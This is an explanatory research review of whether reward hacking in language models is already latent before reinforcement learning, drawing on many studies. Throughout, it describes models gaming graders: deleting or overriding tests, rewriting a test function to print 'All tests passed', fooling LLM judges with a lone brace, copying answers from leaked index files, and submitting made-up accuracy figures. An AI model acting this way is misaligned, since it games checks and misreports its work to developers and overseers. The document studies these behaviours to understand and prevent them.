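# Whether reward hacking is latent in a language model before reinforcement learning

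## Training stages and what a latent disposition to hack would be

Reward hacking occurs when a system that learns from a score gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models rely on RL to improve coding and mathematics because a program can often grade the answers. Some of the resulting models have learned to rewrite the tests for their code or to hard-code the outputs the tests require.

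Reward hacking appears during RL, which suggests that RL causes it, but the weeks of training before RL may already have supplied most of what the model needs to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask whether hacking comes purely from RL or is already latent in the model when RL begins. The answer depends heavily on what "latent" means, because the word can mean at least four things, and a model may have a latent disposition to hack in one sense but not in another.

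### The stages of training

A language model starts with random weights, and pre-training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training. The resulting model, called a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge about the world and about code, but it doesn't consistently answer questions. Given half a test file, it will complete the file the way such files usually continue.

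Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller dataset, 100 billion tokens in Olmo's case, weighted towards mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added examples of instructions with answers, and reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of these traces. A model trained on a mix with this material averaged 48.7 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on a mix of the same size without it. A further stage trains the model to handle long documents.

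Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to respond by training it to imitate example responses. When another, usually stronger, model wrote those responses, the procedure is called distillation. For a large block of Python problems in the Olmo data, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers per problem, and Ettinger and colleagues kept the answers that passed test cases generated by GPT-4.1. This outcome-based filtering removes answers that fail the tests but keeps any that pass by gaming them.

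Many developers next train the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

RL with automatic graders is the last stage of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides the work between a generator and a trainer. The generator samples responses, known as rollouts, from the current model, and a grader scores them. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring rollouts more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The model is not shown good answers at this stage and is rewarded only for responses it produces itself, so its earlier habits matter a lot.

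The grader may be a set of unit tests, a rule that compares the final answer with a reference, or a second language model acting as judge. Any of these can accept wrong answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven openly available judges on a list of degenerate answers, and one accepted a lone opening brace as correct for 84.7% of the mathematics problems.

### Proxy reward and true reward

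Suppose a model is asked to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The working folder holds one file for the function and another with five checks, and the model can edit both. The training program runs the checks and gives a proxy reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The true reward, which the developer cares about but the training program never computes, is 1 if the function returns the right median for every list and 0 otherwise.

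| What the model does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct function | 1 | 1 |
| Mishandles lists of even length, and a check catches it | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the function empty and deletes the checks | 1 | 0 |
| Mishandles lists of even length, and no check covers them | 1 | 0 |
| Writes a correct function and deletes the checks anyway | 1 | 1 |

A model that leaves the function empty and deletes the checks is reward hacking, and deleting the checks is the exploit. A bug that the checks don't catch earns the same two rewards, but it is an ordinary mistake. A model that solves the problem and then deletes the checks has tampered with the grader without gaining anything, so a count based only on the two rewards does not include this tampering.

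Khalifa and colleagues define a hack as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. This definition is reliable in the arithmetic game they built, because only tampering with a file can produce that combination there. For ordinary coding benchmarks, they had to use a language model to separate exploits from honest failures. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hacking rates on realistic tasks therefore include some labeling error that rates in purpose-built environments avoid.

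### Four things "latent" can mean

The least demanding sense is knowledge of the exploit. A model has this knowledge if, when asked how a program could pass the median checks without computing a median, it answers that one could delete them. A current chat model would very likely pass this test. Some experiments supply part of the knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, where the system prompt hints at exploits such as exiting the program before any test runs. This design is sensible for studying how hacking affects a model afterwards, but it can't show whether the model would have found the exploit without the hints.

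Ability here means being able to carry out a hack. To measure it, an experimenter tells the model to pass the tests by any means and counts how many attempts earn the proxy reward. Knowledge that test files are editable is not enough, because the model may still write a broken one.

Propensity is the rate at which the model uses the exploit when nobody has asked for it. To measure it, researchers sample many responses to ordinary prompts and count the hacks. Lyu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and found that 19 of 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, matched at least one of fourteen known tricks for fooling a judge. If a sample of only 1,000 responses contains no hacks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an RL run of 76,800 rollouts, the size Lyu and colleagues used, would contain about 230 hacks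 even if training never raised the rate. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution, so a count on easy problems may be too low.

Experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) suggest that a model need not acquire knowledge, ability and propensity in that order, because it can be disposed to hack before it has the skill to succeed. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems with write access to the test function, and never prompted the models to use it. A large fraction of rollouts tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained assertions that the model's own solution could not satisfy.

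In the last, comparative sense, a model has a hacking prior if something in its earlier training makes it turn to an exploit under RL sooner, or more often, than a matched model without that training. Sampling from a single model can't establish this. An experimenter has to take two copies of a model whose earlier training differs in one respect, train both with the same RL, preferably several times with different random seeds, and compare when hacking starts and how far it goes. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their model on data containing the judge-fooling tricks and another on the same data without them. When both were trained against the same judge, all three runs of the first version ended in exploitation, and none of the three runs of the second did.

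A model can have a hacking prior even when its measured propensity to hack is near zero, so an audit that finds no hacking before RL does not rule one out. In the Countdown-Code study, most of the larger models almost never hacked after fine-tuning on data containing a small share of hacks, but they learned to hack within 100 steps of RL. A model fine-tuned on the same data with the hacks removed stayed near zero throughout. Fine-tuning on the hacks may have left a hacking rate too low to show up in a modest sample but high enough to produce hacks over thousands of rollouts, or it may have changed how fast the rate rises once a hack is rewarded.

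The computing time needed for the comparison also skews the evidence. Repeating a fine-tuning run with cleaner data takes much less time than repeating pre-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put everything up to the finished base model at about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and SFT, DPO and RL together at about nine days. Experimenters who want to know what pre-training contributes therefore tend to imitate it by training a finished model further on documents they have written for the purpose.

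### Three accounts of where hacking comes from

On one account, the model discovers the exploit during RL. It starts with no particular tendency to hack, random variation in its rollouts eventually produces an edited test file, and the reward reinforces that behavior. On a second account, hacking originates in pre-training. Web text includes programmers' workarounds, skipped tests and essays about systems that gamed their scores, so the base model has already learned the elements of hacking and RL only selects them. On a third account, hacking comes from SFT. The teacher model cheated in a few of its demonstrations, the filter let them through, and the student learned to imitate them.

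These accounts partly compete when they explain a single exploit in a single model, but each can be right about different exploits. The lone brace and related exploits were so rare in the small Qwen model that runs without prior fine-tuning on them never exploited them within 300 steps. Wu and Tang's models, however, rewrote tests from the first step without any such fine-tuning.

Khalifa and colleagues found something similar within one environment. A 7-billion-parameter model that went through contaminated SFT and then RL hacked almost exclusively by overriding the checking function. A 3-billion-parameter model that skipped the SFT also learned to hack, but it left the checks alone and changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT, but it fits the idea that demonstrations teach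 a particular exploit along with any general willingness to hack. More than one account can also be true. Pre-training might supply the ability to write a fake test file, SFT might add a small propensity to use it, and RL might raise the rate to nearly 100%. In that case, it makes more sense to ask how much the hacking would change without a given stage's contribution than to attribute the hacking to a single stage.

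The best remedy depends on where the exploit comes from. If the model finds it through ordinary sampling, cleaning the fine-tuning data will not help much, and the grader needs fixing instead, either by making the test file read-only or by penalising tampering. If SFT introduced the exploit, someone can check the fine-tuning examples against the true reward once, before RL begins. Khalifa and colleagues recommend this check wherever it is feasible, with a penalty during RL as the fallback. If the exploit comes from pre-training, the remedy would be to remove or counterbalance the text about hacking in the pre-training data. *Shallow Beliefs* tries a version of this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The aim is to limit what the model learns from hacking, rather than to stop the hacking itself.

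Repairing the grader works whatever the origin of the exploit, provided the developer knows where the flaw is and can fix it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that in their own testbed, removing write access would generally be simpler than the remedy they propose. The exploit's origin matters most when the developer cannot fix every flaw in the grader, as when a language model judges free-form answers.

### What "before RL" usually means

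Most studies in this field start from a released, instruction-tuned model and describe its behaviour "before RL", meaning before the RL run under study. The released model may already have been through RL, as the Qwen2.5 models used in much of this work had. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning on more than a million examples, then DPO on about 150,000 pairs chosen partly by running code and matching answers, and then GRPO, an RL method that samples a group of responses to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. So when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the Countdown-Code study learns to hack "via RL alone", it is on at least its second round of RL. The earlier round used a learned reward model instead of unit tests, so it probably did not teach test tampering directly, but researchers cannot determine its influence from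 the later run.

Wu and Tang chose their two main models to avoid this difficulty. They say both were released in late 2024, in the last generation before RL with verifiable rewards became a standard part of post-training. They argue that a model already trained with such RL would confound the experiment, because that earlier training could interact with the hacking or mask it. In the older models, they write, any hacking must emerge "*de novo*" from the experiment's own training.

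The date is slightly off for one of the two, Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft released on 26 February 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft releases new Phi models optimized for multimodal processing, efficiency* (2025). The substance of the claim is better supported. The model card for Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* lists SFT and DPO but no later RL, and the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) states that Microsoft used the reasoning traces it collected from larger models only in a separate experimental version. However, the Qwen report classifies DPO as "offline RL", and by that definition Phi-4-mini has also had some RL.

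The choice of models does not fully support the term "*de novo*". Avoiding earlier RL removes one possible source of hacking but leaves pre-training and SFT in place. Phi-4-mini's pre-training already included instruction-style mathematics and code, along with synthetic text. Attempts to rewrite the tests appeared at the very first step, so ten or so RL updates are not a plausible source of them. Wu and Tang also ran two Qwen3 models, which had been through RL before. Without countermeasures, these ended up hacking in 79.0% and 75.2% of test problems, compared with 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 78.9% for the Llama model. The families differ in too many other ways for these figures to isolate the effect of earlier RL.

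Distillation makes it even harder to separate models from before and after RL, because a model can acquire what RL taught another model without undergoing RL itself. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through RL, generated many of the responses in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to RL, is about as close as an open model of this kind gets to starting without earlier RL influence. But its base model was trained on reasoning traces from o4-mini during mid-training, and o4-mini is the teacher whose unprompted cheating contaminated the Countdown-Code data.

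## Why reinforcement learning depends on what a model already does

RL rewards a model only for its own responses, so an exploit that appears in no rollout gets no reward, even if the grader would always have accepted it. RL therefore seems able to reinforce only behavior that was already latent. This argument is sound for direct reinforcement and allows some useful calculations, but it proves less about where reward hacking comes from than it first seems to.

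### Exposure

Let N be the number of rollouts per training step, p the model's propensity to use the exploit, and a the probability that the grader accepts it. On average N × p rollouts in a step contain the hack, and a fraction a of those earn the reward. The expected number of rewarded hacks per step is therefore

exposure = N × p × a

Lyu and colleagues use exposure to forecast which flaw in a judge a model will exploit first. Exposure is how often the model tries a trick multiplied by how often the judge accepts it, so a trick tried once in 100 rollouts and accepted one time in ten has the same exposure as one tried once in 1,000 and always accepted.

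Their runs drew 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 rollouts. If the grader always accepts an exploit and the model's propensity to use it is one in 100,000, a run would contain about 0.8 hacks on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^76,800, or 54%. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds could therefore easily differ in whether they contain the hack. At a propensity of one in 1,000, the expected number is about 77, and a run with no hacks is practically impossible.

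Both figures assume that the propensity stays at its starting value. Rewarding a hack makes it more likely at the next step, so the real count for a rewarded exploit will be higher. But a single reward has very little effect because each update changes the model only slightly. In one of Lyu and colleagues' control runs, an unseeded model produced five responses that fooled the judge in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never became common. The tricks that took over in their main runs had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards first. A hack that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would need 30 million rollouts to collect 300 rewards if its rate stayed constant. A developer who samples 100 times as many rollouts per step would see an exploit 100 times rarer just as often, so a hack that never appears in an academic experiment may appear in a commercial one.

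The exploit also has to do better than the model's other responses. Most of these RL methods score a response relative to an average, so an exploit becomes more common only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the model's output overall. In one run, the grader accepted an exploit 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% it already accepted overall, and the exploit's frequency stayed flat.

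### When a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward

Exposure describes how hacking gets started. A standard result describes where training would end if it reached its optimum. Many RL set-ups include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one. The best distribution under this objective is

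π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x before RL, r(x,y) is the reward for that response, and ∝ means the values still need rescaling to sum to one. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof. It uses a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus r(y)/β, plus a constant.

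Dividing the expression for a hack by the expression for an honest solution to the same prompt removes the constant:

π*(hack) / π*(honest) = [π₀(hack) / π₀(honest)] × exp((r_hack − r_honest)/β)

If the grader gives both the same reward, the last factor equals 1 and the ratio is the same after training as before. RL moves probability from failures to hacks and honest solutions in the proportions in which the model already produced them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a weaker penalty doesn't change this, because β has dropped out. They wanted to explain why RL makes a model's outputs less varied, but the result holds for any two responses that receive the same reward.

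Suppose a model hacks a hard problem in 0.1% of attempts and solves it honestly in 0.01%. It hacks an easier problem just as often but solves it honestly half the time. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula gives the following shares of all responses.

| | Hard problem: hacks | Hard problem: honest | Easier problem: hacks | Easier problem: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |
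| Strong penalty (β = 1) | 0.27% | 0.03% | 0.15% | 73% |
| Weaker penalty (β = 0.1) | 87% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.05) | 91% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The model starts out equally likely to hack on both problems, but ends up hacking about 91% of the time on one and about 0.2% of the time on the other. A hacking rate measured before RL is therefore hard to interpret without the honest success rate.

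The result is quite sensitive to the assumption of equal rewards. If the grader always accepts the honest solution but accepts the hack only 90% of the time, about 58% of the final solutions to the hard problem are hacks at β = 0.05, because the formula turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The formula also treats every prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. If training rewards a model for editing tests on hard problems, the model could start editing them on easy ones too, where the formula predicts almost no hacking.

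### Group normalisation and hard problems

Difficulty has a further effect in GRPO, which converts the reward of each response in a group into an advantage, the number that determines how hard the update pushes that response up or down. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction q of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − q)/q). In a group of eight, a lone success gets √7, or about 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes, each success gets 1.0 and each failure −1.0. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, as Lyu and colleagues' did, gives each success 2.47 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.) If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

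On a problem the model can solve half the time, a hack gets the same modest advantage as each of the several honest solutions in its group. On a problem the model almost never solves, a hack is usually the only success in its group, so it gets the full 2.65. When Lyu and colleagues trained on both kinds of problem, rewarded responses on the hard problems had about 2.6 times the advantage of those on the easier ones, and exploitation appeared only on the hard problems. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap, but a lone success still gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each of four successes.

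An honest success on a hard problem gets the same 2.65, so difficulty alone does not favour hacking. Hacking is favoured when the model hacks more often than it solves the problem honestly, which can happen on very hard problems even if hacks are rare.

### Where the sampling argument is weaker

The claim that RL reinforces only what is already there is always true if taken literally, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every possible exploit has some probability before RL starts. Some developers sample with a cut-off that removes the least likely tokens, in which case an exploit that needs one of them has zero probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, acknowledge that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given astronomically many samples. With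 a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, random typing would produce a given 20-token exploit less than once in 10^100 attempts, and nobody would call that exploit latent. Calling an exploit latent is therefore informative only if we also give the rate at which it occurs. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses the term "effective support" to mean that successes occur often enough to turn up within a feasible sampling budget. For hacks, the natural budget is the number of rollouts in the planned run.

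Updates also change the probability of responses the model did not sample. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so lowering the probability of a failure must raise that of other responses, and the network's shared weights determine which ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give evidence of this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They updated Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics problems for which all eight rollouts had failed. These updates could only make the failures less likely, since there were no successes to reinforce, yet on difficult benchmarks the model then solved more problems within 256 attempts than it had before RL. Standard GRPO would produce no update from such problems, because the advantages are all zero when every rollout fails, but it does lower the probability of failures when some rollouts succeed and others fail.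 A hack could gain probability in the same indirect way until the model samples it, although nothing in this mechanism favours hacks over other untried responses.

A model can also assemble an exploit from steps that it has learned separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) shows this for honest solutions in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Before RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could write the pattern A/B+C but very rarely did so for a puzzle that called for it. The experimenters removed every puzzle whose solution had this form, or extended it to four numbers, from the training data. The model still learned to produce such solutions, first with three numbers and then with four. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that earned no reward on hard graph searches learned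 to solve them once its training data included easier ones, apparently because it could reuse moves such as following a branch and backtracking.

Test tampering is also made up of ordinary steps. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, an honest solution requires editing the file that also holds the target number, so changing the target is only a small departure from the edit the model must make anyway. A model could have almost no tendency to carry out the complete exploit even if it routinely performs each of the steps.

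Many runs omit the KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues used none, and Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared RL algorithms. Without it, the ratio result no longer determines the outcome, because a model that always hacks and a model that always solves the problem earn the same maximum reward. The starting rates still matter, perhaps more than before. In a toy model with one adjustable score per response, converted to probabilities by a softmax, exact gradient ascent on the expected reward raises each score at a rate of π(y) times the difference between that response's reward and the average reward. Of two responses with equal rewards, the more common one therefore rises faster and its lead widens. If the hard problem has one hack and one honest solution, hacks approach 100% instead of 91%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly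 observes that the pressure towards a single outcome comes from maximising expected reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. A real run samples a few responses at a time, so chance can give either the hack or the honest solution an early lead.

### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Researchers have debated whether RL can give a model abilities that its starting version lacked. Almost all of this work concerns honest problem solving, but it is the best available test of the sampling argument.

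Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The RL-trained models were better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On a set of olympiad-style problems, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, by fine-tuning on its reasoning, beat its own starting model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, while distillation can add new ones.

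They also checked whether the starting model's success at high k came only from lucky guesses. Among the hardest problems that the model solved on a school-mathematics benchmark, 24 of 25 had at least one response with sound reasoning. Their test of whether the starting model would have written the RL model's answers is more limited, since it covers 16 responses from each model to just two problems. They left open whether much larger RL runs would change the results.

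In their reply, Chen and colleagues question the measure itself. If a model solves a problem in one rollout out of eight, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but can narrow the model's range of answers and lower pass@256 on other problems. A falling average can also hide real gains. During ordinary RL, some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, although a larger number stopped being solved. Still, zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, so some of these problems may have been solvable all along. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a starker case, in which a vision-language model solved none of a class of mazes even with 512 attempts at each, while its RL-trained version solved about 10%. Training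 on shorter mazes probably taught it the parts of the task.

Others attribute the narrowing of a model's capabilities to short training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early stage in which RL exploits what already works and narrows those capabilities, followed by a stage in which prolonged training explores and expands them. Longer runs do not always produce that expansion. *BroRL* (2025) continued training from a checkpoint that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With more steps of the same kind, performance stagnated and then declined, but sampling more rollouts per prompt produced further gains. This is roughly what we would expect if RL can reinforce a rare success only when it is sampled, and the same should apply to rare hacks.

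*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus with hardly any reward, followed by an abrupt jump, and takes this as a sign that RL can discover new procedures. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for that, because steady amplification of a very rare behaviour looks much the same. If a behaviour's frequency starts at one in 100,000 and doubles every 20 steps, it takes 200 steps to reach 1% but only about 120 more to pass 60%. A reward hack that appears late in a run may likewise have been present at a very low rate from the start.

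*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the question of a hacking prior. It compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B after identical RL on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished near 60% and Llama near 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. Fine-tuning Llama on examples of these habits before RL let it catch up, and this worked just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on filler text of the same length had no such effect. Continued pre-training on mathematical web pages selected for the habits also closed the gap. Models with nearly the same score before RL can therefore respond very differently to it, and a modest amount of earlier training can account for the difference.

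Work from late 2026 suggests that the choice between adding and sharpening is too crude. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model to which RL had been applied directly. RL raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These insertions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. Sharpening the base model, by sampling in a way that favours its most probable responses, recovered none of the gain on these problems. RL had therefore changed few token choices, but the new choices were not already the base model's most likely ones.

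Qu proposes that the effect of RL depends on the model's starting state. If the model produces complete solutions within a feasible number of samples, RL amplifies them. If it has all the component skills but rarely combines them, RL may or may not teach it the combination. If it lacks a component, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks, some versions performed every component reliably but did not improve under RL because they never sampled a complete solution. Including a modest number of worked examples of combined skills in the earlier training was enough to make RL effective. This account fits most of the conflicting results, though it rests on small models and artificial tasks.

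### What carries over to hacks

Most of the exploits researchers have studied are much simpler than the mathematics in this dispute. Deleting a test or making a checking function return "true" takes a line or two of code of a kind common in the model's training data. RL only has to make such exploits more frequent, so even if it can create new mathematical skills, that wouldn't show that it created these hacks. Exploits that require a long sequence of actions in an unfamiliar system are more like the hard mathematics, and how often the model completes one before RL may be a poor guide to whether RL will produce it.

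If a few tokens can redirect a whole solution, as Zhang and colleagues' result suggests, a hack may also depend on one decision, such as opening the test file instead of the solution file. The model could then complete the hack using its ordinary coding habits. The starting rate of hacking would be roughly the probability of that decision times the probability of following through.

The sampling budgets usually used in the dispute are also too small to detect hacks reliably. If a model hacks in one of every 10,000 responses, 256 samples would include a hack only 2.5% of the time, and an auditor relying on pass@256 would probably conclude that RL had created the exploit.

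The results from Gandhi and colleagues and from Qu suggest that a little fine-tuning data can determine whether RL produces large gains, even when that data barely changes the model's score before RL. If that holds for hacks, a few demonstrations that a filter misses could make an exploit that RL would never have sampled common enough for RL to sample and soon amplify. The finding about wrong answers suggests that demonstrations of failed hacks might work too, although Gandhi and colleagues tested only legitimate reasoning habits.

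## Models that were not seeded: how often they hack before and during reinforcement learning

An unseeded model is one to which the experimenters have added no hacks or text about hacks, although its developer's own data may have contained both. Its hacking rate is the baseline for every experiment in which researchers plant hacks. Some researchers measure this baseline by giving finished models tasks with loopholes and counting the exploits. Others train models with RL against flawed graders and see whether hacking appears. In some RL runs hacking becomes the dominant behavior within a few dozen steps, while in others it doesn't increase over 800 steps.

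### Finished models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks such as tracing a fault through server logs or speeding up a program. The models worked in a sandbox with a shell and Python, and their instructions mentioned neither grading nor cheating. As in many public benchmarks, they could access grading scripts and leftover metadata. When asked to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, OpenAI's o3 came across an index file that already contained the answer and copied it. Another task was to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that it never loaded the classifier, and submitted made-up figures with an empty file.

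The most useful comparison for the origin of hacking is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which come from the same pre-trained model. DeepSeek applied RL directly to that model to make R1-Zero, while V3's later training centred on SFT. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. On harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same exploits but took more work to complete honestly, the rates were 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

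The two models share their pre-training, so it can't explain the gap, but RL did not necessarily create the hacking. R1-Zero's RL may have raised the rate, V3's SFT may have lowered it, or both. Thaman did not test the pre-trained model itself. If that model would hack in 14% of attempts once it could follow instructions, RL need not have added anything. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole post-training, and V3's "SFT-focused" label does not mean it was trained without RL.

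The count for V3 is also tiny. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.1% to 2.6%, fits about two exploits in some 280 attempts, compared with nearly 40 for R1-Zero. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but V3's exact rate is too uncertain to rely on. V3's main exploit was reading leaked metadata, and all three false alarms Thaman found when checking 50 flagged runs by hand were in that category. Thaman also gives V3 separate rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for four families of jobs. With roughly 70 attempts per family, a single exploit would be 1.4%, so these rates can't have been calculated directly from counts and shouldn't be treated as four confirmations. All the rates include runs in which the model used an exploit and also got the right answer.

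Other developers' models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of attempts, and o3, which had much more RL for reasoning, used them in 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with RL, used none on the standard jobs and stayed below 2% on the hard ones. The rate of hacking must therefore also depend on what the RL rewarded and what the developer combined it with.

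Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, make the stronger claim that listing answers instead of finding a general rule occurs only in models trained by RL with automatic graders. Their tasks describe a set of trains and ask for a logical rule that identifies the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that only tests whether each train is labelled correctly will accept the list. To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and run the same answer again, which still works only if it is a real rule.

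On 1,000 such tasks, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced no lists, while GPT-5 nano produced 368. However, the results don't fit the claim cleanly. The abstract names Olmo 3 among the models that take the shortcut, but the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 never did. Among the Olmo models, only Olmo 3.1, which had a longer RL stage, produced any lists, in 13 tasks. GPT-5 mini went from no lists at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort without further training, so a zero for a model that writes short answers is weak evidence about its disposition. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid programs. Helff and colleagues also had to presume which closed models had been through this kind of RL.

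### Checkpoints from before RL

The most direct way to learn what pre-training contributes would be to sample a model that has had no other training. But such a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions or call tools, so if it never hacks, it may not have attempted the task. Papers that report a rate for the "base model" often mean a model that has had further training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses the term for three instruction-tuned models, and Khalifa and colleagues use it for a group that includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Khalifa and colleagues report a 4% hacking rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, before any training of their own. The labeling errors described earlier could account for much of a rate this low.

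Olmo 3 offers a checkpoint from after SFT and DPO but before RL. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter version on the train puzzles, one against the weak checker, which accepts lists, and one against the strict checker, which renames the trains. In the copy trained against the weak checker, both checkers' scores rose together for about 250 steps, so lists were too rare at first to make the scores differ noticeably. Then the weak checker's score kept climbing while the strict checker's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the copy trained against the strict checker, so lists had to be rewarded in order to spread. The reward curves are too coarse to show whether the starting checkpoint already wrote one list in 1,000 responses or one in a million.

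Older evidence for an origin before RL comes from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models repeated a user's stated opinions, and that models with no RL did so about as much as models trained with it, so the habit can come from pre-training. Sycophancy is not reward hacking by itself, but it becomes an exploit when the grader rewards it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* presents a medical chat environment with such a grader, in which RL strengthens Qwen3-4B's sycophancy and the model learns to hack by being sycophantic.

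### Hacking that emerges without prompting

Wu and Tang tracked hacking step by step in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompt contained a LeetCode problem and the signature of the function to write. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, plus another 3 if it passed every test. The model could replace the real tests just by including its own version of the test function, run_tests, in its response.

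The runs went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds for each model. In the first ten steps or so, the models produced many failed test rewrites of the kind described earlier, which still contained assertions. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but the new test function just printed a message such as "All tests passed", whatever the solution did. This behavior soon dominated the run.

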